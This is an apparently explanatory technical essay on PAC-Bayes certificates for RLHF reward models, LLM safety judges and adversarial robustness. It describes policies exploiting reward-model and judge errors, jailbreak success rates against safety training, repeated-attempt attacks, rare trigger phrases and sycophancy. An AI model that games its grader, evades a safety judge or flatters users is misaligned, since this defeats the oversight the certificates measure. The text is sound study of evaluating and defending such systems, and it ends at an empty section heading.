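A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but can't reliably check whether a reply is helpful or safe, so companies train a second model to grade replies. A reward model scores responses during training, and a safety judge decides after release whether to block or allow them. Both take their inputs from another language model, and that model changes, often because the company trains it to earn better scores from the grader.

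### Reward shift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model (the policy) to write responses with high predicted rewards. D is the distribution from which the compared prompts and responses were drawn, and D′ is the distribution of prompts and responses from the current policy. Each policy update changes D′ but not D. Tang, Chen and He (2026) call the mismatch between D and D′ reward shift and include it in a PAC-Bayes bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

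The analysis also covers the penalty that most RLHF methods subtract from the reward to keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the version from before RLHF. For each response, the penalty is β times the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The average log ratio is a KL divergence between distributions of data, and it equals KL(D′‖D) if the reference model wrote the responses that people compared and the prompts come from the same distribution. A few responses can have enormous log ratios, so trainers often clip them to between −τ and τ.

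A developer can compute the average predicted reward minus the clipped penalty, using n prompts and K responses to each. The quantity of interest is the average true reward minus the exact penalty, over all of D′. Tang and colleagues divide the gap between these two numbers into three parts:

- Sampling error arises because n and K are finite.
- Reward shift error is the reward model's average error on the current policy's responses.
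- KL clipping error is the difference between the clipped and exact penalties.

For rewards between 0 and 1, their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once, the gap is at most

(1 + 2βτ)(1 + 1/√K) √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / 2n) + C√L + βE

where L is the reward model's mean squared error under D, and E is the average amount by which the size of the log ratio exceeds τ under D′. C is the coverage coefficient, averaged over Q. For a single policy, it is the square root of the average squared importance weight under D, so it equals 1 when D′ is the same as D.

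The sampling term comes from the usual change of measure, applied once to the draw of prompts and once to the draw of responses. The proof has a small gap because λ must be fixed in advance, as in Catoni's bound, but is then optimized for each Q. Adding the usual ln √n, or 4.6 nats for 10,000 prompts, should repair this. Even with the repair, the sampling term is only about 0.08 at 95% confidence for a developer choosing among 20 saved versions of a policy, with 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05 and τ = 10.

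### How training magnifies a reward model's errors

The reward shift term can be much larger. Importance weighting turns the reward model's average error under D′ into a weighted average under D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most C√L, where C is the root-mean-square weight and L is the mean squared error, both under D.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99% of responses under D but gives the highest score to the other 1%, which deserve the lowest. Its average error is 0.01, and its root-mean-square error is 0.1. RLHF pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses. If the policy ends up writing only responses from that 1%, every importance weight there is 100, so C is 10 and C√L is 1. The actual error is also 1, so the bound is exact. If the policy instead moved to a random 1% of responses, C would be the same, but the reward model would probably make few errors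 on them.

Tang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that measured the effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a learned reward and tracked how the gap between it and a stronger reference reward grew.

The KL penalty limits the shift, but not enough to keep this bound small. C is at least exp(KL(D′‖D)/2). If a policy differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, the divergence for a 500-token response is 10 nats, and C is at least 148. The bound is then vacuous unless the reward model's root-mean-square error is below 0.7% of the reward scale. C can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite.

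### Which terms a developer can measure

| Term | What it depends on | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | n, K, β, τ and KL(Q‖P) | Yes |
| KL clipping error | Log ratios of responses from the current policy | Yes as an estimate, but a guaranteed limit needs an assumption about extreme values |
| Coverage coefficient, C | Importance weights of prompts and responses | Partly, and a few very large weights can dominate the estimate |
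| Reward-model error, L | True rewards | Not from ordinary preference data |

The importance weight of a case is a ratio for the prompt times a ratio for the response. A developer with access to both models can calculate the response ratio but rarely knows the prompt ratio. L is even harder to determine. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it is "typically not directly observable", because people only say which of two responses is better, not what reward each deserves. Their paper contains no experiments and does not evaluate the bound numerically.

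In the paper's bound, a larger τ increases the sampling term and reduces the clipping error. The best τ for a single policy clips a smaller fraction of responses as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence, it clips 4.4%. If every response costs the same, collecting one response to each of many prompts gives a tighter bound than collecting several responses to fewer prompts. A company can reduce the reward shift term by improving the reward model's fit under D or by collecting new comparisons of responses closer to those of the current policy.

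Another remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model with importance weights and proves bounds on the estimation error with and without them. As with logged episodes, the difficulty is the high variance of the weights. If both responses in a comparison came from the old policy, the correcting weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response, so it varies even more than the weight of a single response.

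If people can rate responses on the intended scale, a developer can avoid both C and L. The developer could estimate the finished policy's average true reward to within 4.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, from ratings of 1,000 of its responses, each to a different prompt. After further training, the developer would need new ratings.

### A safety judge for a fixed generator

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner, obtains actual certificates by assuming that the model being judged, which it calls the generator, stays the same. The judge classifies each case, a user's prompt with the generator's response, as safe or unsafe. The loss is 1 if the judge disagrees with the human label and 0 if it agrees.

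The method adapts existing safety judges to a new set of safety categories. It uses the same labelled pairs to train the adapter and compute the certificate. As in the previous section, the prior is based on description length.

For Llama Guard 3, a judge with 8 billion weights in 32 layers, the paper's smallest adapter has one adjustable number per layer. Fixed matrices expand each number into weight changes, as in TinyLoRA. Each number is rounded to −1, 0 or 1 and takes 2 bits, so all 32 take 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert its rounded number back into a weight change, which adds 512 bits and brings the whole description to 576 bits. The paper's new adapter, LoRA-GT, uses a single scale for all the layers, which cuts the description to 80 bits.

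Suppose a judge with an 80-bit adapter disagrees with the labels on 10% of 10,000 training pairs. Marking where the adapter's description ends raises its length to 91 bits, or 63 nats, and the confidence term adds 8 nats at 95% confidence. The right-hand side of the kl bound is 71/10,000, or 0.0071, and the largest q with kl(0.10‖q) ≤ 0.0071 is about 14%. The 576-bit description would give about 21%. The published certificates also count a few other bits, such as those for the random seed and chosen settings.

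### Results for five judges

Lamb and colleagues tested two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. The table gives the range across the five judges on each of four public benchmarks. The limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Labelled cases | Source of responses | Certified error limit, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary adapter |
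|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | Ten open-weight models | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | None (prompts only) | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | Alpaca-7B | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, most of the limits are within about a percentage point of the test error. The certificates depend much more on the length of the adapter's description than on the size of the judge. The certificates for the ordinary adapters, which took up 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, were all vacuous.

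But the ordinary adapters were also more accurate. Lamb and colleagues describe the accuracy lost to compression as generally slight. That is fair for most judges on BeaverTails, but on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard had a test error of 28.2% with LoRA-GT and 11.8% with an ordinary adapter.

A held-out bound can certify the more accurate judge. The largest Qwen3Guard with an ordinary adapter had an error rate of 14.1% on the 33,396 BeaverTails test pairs. This gives an upper bound of about 14.7% on its error rate, even after allowing for the choice among six versions of the adapter. The best PAC-Bayes bound on that benchmark is 16.9%.

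The PAC-Bayes approach is most useful when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with held-out bounds that set aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. With very little data set aside, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates at around 10%, which is about 80 pairs for Egida.

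The paper also certifies the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between a judge's predicted probability of harm and the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT limits were between 0.129 and 0.160. On Egida, they were between 0.307 and 0.337, which is worse than the 0.25 that a judge gets by always answering 50%. The paper calls these limits non-vacuous because they are below 1, but they don't show that the probabilities are informative.

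### When the generator changes

Each certificate applies to one distribution of prompts and responses. According to Lamb and colleagues, any of the following changes to that distribution voids it:

- new weights for the generator
- a different decoding procedure, such as a different amount of randomness in choosing tokens
- a new system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the generator
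- a different distribution of user prompts.

We can call the first three generator shift, because they change the responses even if users keep asking the same questions. A bounded-shift certificate is little help here, because small per-token changes add up over a response. An ordinary certificate of 14% becomes vacuous at a divergence of 1.97 nats. At 0.02 nats per token, a response reaches that divergence in about 100 tokens.

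The Egida certificates also don't carry over to any one of the ten models that wrote the responses. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, the density ratio between one model's responses and the full set can be as high as 10. Multiplying a 36% limit by 10 gives 360%, which is vacuous.

The paper's remedy is to recompute the certificate by running the unchanged judge once over a labelled sample from the new distribution. The same sample also allows a held-out bound, which is much tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. With 1,000 new pairs and an error rate of 10%, the held-out bound is about 12.5%, while the PAC-Bayes bound for an 80-bit adapter is about 25%. PAC-Bayes becomes useful again only if the company also retrains the judge on the new pairs.

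Running the judge takes little compute, but people have to label the new pairs. A company that revised its system prompt every week and labelled 1,000 pairs each time would need 52,000 labels a year. If it released new weights only twice a year and changed nothing else, it would need 2,000.

Generators go out of date quickly. BeaverTails dates from 2023, so its certificates, computed in 2026, concern a generator that was at least three years old. Egida's responses come partly from Qwen2.5 models, and the Qwen team had released Qwen3.5 by February 2026. These certificates demonstrate the method, but a company with a newer generator would need its own labelled sample. It might also need longer cases, because the researchers removed prompts over 5,000 characters and responses over 10,000 from Egida and Aegis, and an AI agent's record of a day's work could be far longer.

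Training the generator on the judge's verdicts is particularly risky. As with a reward model, this training favours responses that the judge approves, including harmful ones that it wrongly approves. The judge's error rate on the new responses could then be far above the certified limit, even though the judge has not changed. Deliberate attacks on the judge can have a similar effect.

### Missed harms and false alarms

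The certified error rate gives equal weight to allowing a harmful response and blocking a harmless one. Suppose 5% of a generator's responses are harmful. A judge that approved everything would have an error rate of 5%, well within a certified limit of 14%, but it would miss every harmful response. Another judge with the same error rate could catch every harmful response and block about one in nineteen harmless ones.

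A company can instead certify the two error rates separately. To limit missed harms, it applies the bound to the harmful pairs alone, so only those pairs count towards n. If 500 of the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example were harmful and the judge missed 10% of them, the limit on missed harms would be about 32%, rather than 14%. A held-out bound from 500 fresh harmful pairs would give about 13.6%. If 5% of responses are harmful, finding 500 harmful ones means labelling about 10,000 responses, and a safer generator would require more.

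The proportion of harmful responses also affects whether a certificate for the judge still holds when the generator changes. Suppose the judge misses half of all harmful responses and blocks 2% of harmless ones. Its error rate is 4.4% when 5% of responses are harmful, but 16.4% when 30% are. A generator that produced harmful responses more often would therefore raise the judge's overall error rate, even if the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses stayed the same.

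### The measured loss and the intended loss

Lamb and colleagues assume that the labels are correct. Their certificates therefore bound how often the judge disagrees with the labels, which can differ from how often it is wrong about harm. On BeaverTails, all five judges had error rates between 14.0% and 14.6% with ordinary adapters. Ambiguous or inconsistent labels may account for some of this error, since neither larger judges nor 300,000 training pairs lowered the rate much.

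Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, makes the distinction explicit. The intended loss depends on what people really want, while the observable loss depends on the feedback they give. A PAC-Bayes bound computed from feedback limits only the expected observable loss. To limit the intended loss, Cao adds an assumption that it is at most α times the expected observable loss plus β, for some known constants α and β. (This β is unrelated to the RLHF penalty.)

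For a judge that gives yes-or-no answers, α can be 1 and β can be the label error rate, because whenever the judge is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too. Suppose careful reviewers recheck 200 randomly chosen labels from the same distribution and find 10 mistakes. The held-out bound then limits the label error rate to about 9.7% at 95% confidence. Adding this to the judge's limit of 14% limits the judge's true error rate to about 24%, with 90% confidence that both limits hold. This result depends on the accuracy of the reviewers' own judgments.

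More labels of the same kind tighten the first limit but don't reduce the error rate of the labels. If annotators tend to approve confident but dangerous medical advice, a judge can learn to agree with them almost perfectly, and its certificate would look better as it learned their mistake more accurately.

Cao also proves a lower limit on error that more labelled cases can't overcome. Suppose a person has one of M equally likely intentions, the context gives no clue which one, and the feedback conveys at most c nats about it. If acting on the wrong intention counts as a failure, the failure rate of any learner is at least

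1 − (c + ln 2)/ln M

A yes-or-no response conveys at most ln 2 nats of information. With 1,000 possible intentions, the failure rate is therefore at least 80%, however many other cases the learner has seen. Getting the failure rate down to 10% would take feedback that conveys at least 5.5 nats.

This limit depends on each case having a new intention and on the learner using only the feedback for that case. A real prompt usually contains a good deal of information about what the user wants. Several answers about the same intention can also provide more information than a single answer, and so can labels from several people if they make different mistakes. Egida, for example, uses the majority vote of five annotators.

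Cao uses the same quantity c to limit the expected KL(Q‖P). This limit grows in proportion to the number of labels, so the penalty in the square-root bound doesn't shrink to zero. For yes-or-no feedback, the penalty stays at 59 percentage points or more. The judges have much smaller penalties because the measured length of an adapter, 80 bits in the example above, is far below the 10,000 bits that 10,000 yes-or-no labels could contain.

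Cao suggests that a model can learn regularities in people's feedback once it has extracted all the useful information about their intentions, and that this could help explain sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it and leaves measuring c for real feedback to future work.

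## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Attackers look for inputs that a system gets wrong, such as harmful responses that a safety judge approves. PAC-Bayes can still provide a certificate if the cases are drawn at random and the attacker can only alter them, within limits the certifier fixed in advance.

### The worst loss within a fixed set

Suppose an attacker can move one pallet in the warehouse by up to half a metre before each episode. For each floor plan x, let C(x) be the set of floor plans the attacker could produce from it. The worst-case loss of a policy h on x is its highest loss over C(x). Like the ordinary loss, it lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the policy and the floor plan, which is all the theorem requires of a loss. The bound therefore holds for the worst-case loss too, as long as the original floor plans are i.i.d. draws from D. It holds even if the attacker knows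 the policy, because the worst-case loss already assumes the most harmful alteration for that policy.

| Quantity | Source of the case | Source of the alteration | Certifiable from an i.i.d. sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | Chance (D) | None | Yes |
| Average worst-case risk | Chance (D) | Attacker, within C(x) | Yes, with an upper limit on the worst-case loss in each training case |
| Worst risk over all inputs | Attacker | Attacker | No |

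If the robot always fails on even one possible floor plan, its worst-case risk over all inputs is 100%. No sample from D can rule out such a plan, because its probability under D may be one in a billion, or zero.

An attack of this kind is also a distribution shift. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) starts by observing that the adversarial risk under one distribution equals the ordinary risk under another. In this case, D′ is the distribution of altered cases, and it depends on the policy under attack. A limit on KL(D′‖D) may not cover this shift, because altered cases can have zero probability under D.

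The main practical difficulty is computing the worst-case loss on each training case. If a search finds an alteration that makes the policy fail, the worst-case loss is 1, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Searching therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate requires an upper bound.

### Averaging over alterations

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) draw alterations at random instead of searching for the worst one. The distribution they draw from can depend on the case, and they bound the average risk over cases and alterations. This average can't exceed the average worst-case risk, so a bound on it is a weaker guarantee.

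Their classifier is a weighted vote of decision trees. In one experiment, it distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST. The researchers used about 7,000 images to learn the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to learn the posterior and compute the bound. The attacker could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, which allows a change of about 0.036 in each of its 784 pixels.

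For each image, a standard gradient-based attack called PGD was used to find one harmful alteration, which was then copied 100 times with slightly different random noise. The copies do not increase the sample size, because all 100 depend on the same image. The table shows results for different defences used in training. The bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Defence in training | Average risk over sampled alterations | Certified limit on that risk | Error rate under PGD on the final vote |
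|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| Random noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| Alterations from IFGSM, a related attack | 3.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Alterations from PGD | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

The certified limits apply to attacks on the prior's vote, because the theorem needs a distribution of alterations that doesn't depend on Q. A real attacker with access to the classifier would attack the final vote, as in the last column. Those error rates are also below the certified limits, and Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds guarantee the worst-case risk too. But they observed this for only one attack, and a stronger one might find more errors. They prove only that the worst-case risk exceeds the average risk by at most a total variation distance between two distributions of altered images. This distance is very hard to estimate in practice, as Mustafa, Liznerski and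 colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*.

The 2021 paper also bounds a stricter risk, which counts a failure if any of the 100 sampled alterations fools the vote. With the PGD defence, the bound was 13.7% and the measured rate was 2.5%.

### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Other researchers tried to bound the worst-case risk of an ordinary neural network directly. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) extended a 2017 result by Neyshabur and colleagues, which did not consider an adversary.

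The 2017 proof uses a posterior that adds random noise to the trained weights. The network's margin on an input is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If the noise is unlikely to change the margin much on any input, a bound for the noisy networks carries over to the trained one, provided that the training error counts every case with a small margin as a failure.

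With an adversary, changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst, so the networks before and after the change face different inputs. Farnia, Zhang and Tse dealt with this in 2018 by assuming a minimum slope of the loss with respect to the input. Their bound grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by comparing each network's lowest margin over C(x). If two networks' margins differ by at most c on every allowed input, their lowest margins also differ by at most c, even if they occur at different inputs.

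Their bound on the gap between the worst-case risk and its training estimate is, up to a constant and a small confidence term,

√((B + ε)² d² w ln(dw) M / (γ²n))

where B is the maximum length of an unaltered input, ε is the maximum size of the alteration, d is the number of layers, w is their width and γ is the required margin. M measures the size of the weights. The only change from the 2017 bound is that B becomes B + ε. The result also covers other sets C(x), with the length of the longest altered input in place of B + ε.

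The bound is far too large to serve as a certificate. Xiao and colleagues report values above a billion for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, although the actual gap can't exceed 1. The values are this large mainly because √M contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. If each of 16 layers can triple the length of its input, the product is about 43 million.

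The paper uses the bound mainly to explain why adversarially trained networks generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error under attack can reach 50 percentage points. Since the formulas with and without an adversary are so similar, the paper suggests that the difference in generalisation comes from M, which was much larger for the adversarially trained networks in its experiments. This is plausible, but the bound is too large by a factor of a billion, so it is weak evidence about what causes the gap.

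*S2O* (2026) draws on norm-based bounds to improve adversarial training, and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends them to networks that classify graphs. But Bazinet and colleagues describe norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, even without an adversary.

### Non-vacuous certificates through smoothing

Mustafa and colleagues obtained non-vacuous limits on the worst-case risk by changing the classifier. Their method uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common label. If this label has probability p among the noisy copies, no alteration shorter than

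σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 90% and 1.16 for p = 99%.

The method sets the loss to 1 if the label is wrong or the guaranteed radius is smaller than the attacker's limit. This loss is never below the worst-case loss and can be estimated by sampling. The method then applies the ordinary kl bound to it. The resulting certificate covers every attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented.

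The experiments used a network with about 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with about 41 million on CIFAR-10. The certificates were non-vacuous for both, and only slightly higher than the loss they bound, as measured on test images. For CIFAR-10, this required learning the prior from 70% of the training images. With a prior that didn't depend on the data, the posterior did no better than guessing.

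Training the CIFAR-10 network and computing its certificate took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. Computing the certificate alone takes about 45 billion evaluations, because each of 300 networks drawn from Q is tested on 10,000 noisy copies of each of 15,000 images.

The paper gives two versions of the allowance for using only 300 networks. The main text divides a logarithm by the number of images, while the appendix correctly divides it by the number of networks. At a training loss of 40%, the correct allowance is about nine percentage points rather than one.

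More recent work has mostly addressed other settings. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives adversarial certificates, but for a much simpler model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, certify large unmodified image classifiers without an adversary. One has a validation error of 20% and a certified limit of 30%. Mustafa and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 in 2024, for the harder adversarial problem, although García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, describe their own as the first.

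### Guarantees for a single input

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without PAC-Bayes. An operator can take any image that arrives in deployment, whatever distribution it came from, and compute a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label stays the same. If that radius exceeds the limit on the size of the attacker's changes, the unaltered image would have received the same label.

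This guarantee doesn't imply that the label is correct, since a classifier can be wrong about an image and everything near it. It also doesn't predict how many future images will have a large enough radius. The PAC-Bayes certificate limits how often the classifier will be wrong or have too small a radius, but only if the underlying images come from D. An operator could use the certificate to decide whether to deploy the classifier and the radius to decide which answers to trust.

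SmoothLLM applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained language model to produce harmful output. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that whether one copy gets a harmless response is independent of the others. For example, if each of 11 copies has an 80% chance of a harmless response, there is a 98.8% chance that most of the responses will be harmless.

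The proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, since success rates in its tests fell exponentially with the number of changes instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a limit, based on measured attacks, on the probability that the attack still works. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on future attacks being no more resistant to changes than the measured ones.

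### When nobody can list the alterations

For images, it is reasonable to define an alteration that shouldn't change the answer as one within a small Euclidean distance of the original. Text has no comparable definition, because a one-word change can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. If C(x) contains only small spelling changes, the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request. If C(x) contains every possible text, the loss on each case is the worst over all inputs, and the bound will almost certainly be vacuous.

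A developer can instead certify performance against a fixed attack method. The method alters each case, so the loss still depends only on the policy and the original case. But this certificate doesn't cover other methods, and success rates can differ widely. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) tested a safety-trained model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. None of the direct requests succeeded, which would give a held-out upper limit of about 3% on their success rate at 95% confidence. The most effective of ten attack methods succeeded on 61% of the same requests.

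*Lumos* (2025) certifies language models against random draws from a specified distribution of jailbreaks and computes a separate certificate for each prompt. For the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the certified probability of safe behaviour was at least 75% on six of ten prompts. It was at most 21% on three others, and an attacker who could choose the prompt would choose one of those three.

The same problem affects certificates for images. Suppose a classifier has a worst-case risk of 5%, so an attacker can fool it on one image in twenty. If the attacker can choose which of 100 random images to submit, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 99.4%. A bounded-shift certificate doesn't help much, because the attacker can concentrate on cases that are extremely rare under D.

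### An argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues use PAC-Bayes to argue that language models learn harmful behaviour in pretraining, and give a separate argument that safety training can't reliably remove it. They divide each prompt into a query, such as "tell me how to", which an attacker can change, and a concept, such as "a tutorial on making a cake", which the attacker can't. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only their probabilities.

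The PAC-Bayes theorem concerns pretraining on i.i.d. prompts, without an attacker. The loss is the total variation distance between the model's distribution over answers and the true one. If a fraction α of prompts have harmful concepts, the average loss on those prompts is at most

(training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)) / α

A low limit means the model closely imitates the true distribution, including its harmful answers. Su and colleagues argue that the square root is below 1 because the number of distinct prompts greatly exceeds the number of weights. But the limit also divides by α, so if 1% of prompts have harmful concepts, the numerator must be below 0.01 for the limit to be informative. Nobody can compute the training loss, because the true distribution over answers is unknown.

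The jailbreak theorem also assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, even if they are unlikely, and that the attacker can move the model's distribution over answers by a distance ε towards harmful ones by changing the query. The attack succeeds if harmful answers then have a total probability of at least p.

Suppose there are N possible answers, of which H are harmful. For a model drawn from the posterior after safety training, the probability that a successful attack exists is at least

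1 − g(1 − Φ(a + ε√(N − 1)))

where a is roughly (H − 1 − (N − 1)p) / √((N − 1)p(1 − p)). The factor g measures how concentrated the posterior is in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach. It is the highest ratio there between the posterior's density and the density of a uniform distribution over all possible answer distributions.

With 101 possible answers, five of them harmful, and p = 1%, the formula gives a probability of at least 87% when g is 100, even if ε is zero. Once g exceeds about 780, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If safety training confined the model to a thousandth of the possible answer distributions, all beyond the attacker's reach, g would be at least 1,000. For a single model with fixed weights in that region, g is infinite.

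The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks are likely unless safety training concentrates the model in a small, very safe region, which is what safety training tries to do. Su and colleagues consider this difficult because there are far more ways to write a harmful answer than developers can counter with safe examples. But a model can give almost all its probability to a few refusals, no matter how many harmful answers are possible. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out multi-turn conversations and changes in the distribution of prompts over time.

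The argument led Su and colleagues to a useful change in RLHF, which penalises a model for departing from a reference model that may itself give harmful answers. They added a safety instruction to harmful prompts when computing the reference model's answers. Although the trained model remained far from secure, the average success rate over direct requests and the ten attack methods fell from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, and from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

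### Repeated attempts

A certificate usually limits the failure rate for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, and about 300 for a 95% chance of success.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
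|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A persistent attacker can therefore be almost certain to succeed even when the certified average failure rate is small. To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the failure rate must be at most 0.051% per attempt. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence would take about 5,800 fresh cases with no failures. For the safety judge with the 80-bit adapter, the PAC-Bayes bound would need about 140,000 training cases with no failures.

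The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% failure rate. If the model always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, repeating a randomly chosen request doesn't help the attacker, and the success rate stays at 1%. However the failure rate varies across requests, if it averages 1%, the attacker's chance of success from independent attempts on a random request is between 1% and 63%. An image experiment by Viallard and colleagues gave a result near the low end of the possible range. The average risk was 2.1%, and for a similar classifier the risk that at least one of 100 alterations would succeed was only 2.5%, because the alterations of each image were nearly identical. If failures had been independent and all images equally vulnerable, that risk would have been about 88%.

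An attacker who learns from each refusal or switches between requests can do better than independent attempts on one request. To cover this, a developer could count a whole attack session as one case, as Majumdar and colleagues did with a whole robot run, and set the loss to 1 if any attempt in the session succeeded. A certificate would then bound the success rate of persistent attackers, provided that the sampled sessions were independent and future attackers came from the same distribution. The second condition fails if attackers develop new methods in response to the deployed system.

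## Behaviour that depends on cues missing from the test sample

Even without an attacker, a system can fail in deployment because of something that never came up in testing. The warehouse robot might fail only on the rare night when two forklifts block the same aisle, or only when it detects a wireless signal that the test building doesn't have. A larger sample from D would eventually include the blocked aisle, but none would include the signal.

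### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a fixed policy passes n tests drawn independently from D. If its failure rate is R, the probability of this is (1 − R)^n. The upper limit on R is the value at which that probability falls to δ:

R ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% after a thousand tests with no failures.

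The PAC-Bayes version for a posterior with no training failures is

R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n)

which is roughly (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. The table shows how many cases without a failure each method needs at 95% confidence, using the fifty policies and the 80-bit safety judge from earlier sections.

| Failure rate to certify | Held-out bound | PAC-Bayes, one of 50 policies | PAC-Bayes, 80-bit adapter |
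|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,100 | 7,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 16 million | 76 million |

If a single test failed, the number of tests required in the last row would rise from three million to about 4.7 million. The mathematics adapter of 7,726 bits would need to complete about 5.4 billion training tasks without a failure. Even one failure in a million may be too many, because a model that answers a billion requests a day would then fail a thousand times a day.

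### Forecasting failures beyond the test

To get more information from each test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. They call this the elicitation probability. It may be small but above zero for a query that the model refuses a thousand times in a row. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test sample to estimate how high the probability would be for the worst query in a larger sample.

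The forecast assumes that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor, where p is the query's elicitation probability. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each of the next two tenfold increases, the worst query among 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

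The method was tested on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values.

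These forecasts are useful warnings, but they have no guaranteed confidence level. They assume that D′ equals D and that the pattern continues beyond the test data. The pattern would break if a phrase that appears in one query in 50,000 made the model comply every time, because the other queries contain no sign of that phrase's effect.

### Policies that differ only outside the test

Suppose robot policies A and B act alike in every episode D can produce, but B fails whenever it detects the wireless signal, which A ignores. Any sample from D gives the same results for both, so a bound on R′ calculated from that sample has to allow for the worse policy, as with the two kitchen-review worlds.

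PAC-Bayes doesn't avoid this problem. The KL term can differ between A and B if the prior P gives them different probabilities, but that difference reflects only the developer's choice of P. If B has the shorter description, it gets the better certificate.

The developer has the policy itself and could examine its weights or test it with the signal switched on, but it is hard to know what to look for.

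### How the distance between D and D′ limits the damage

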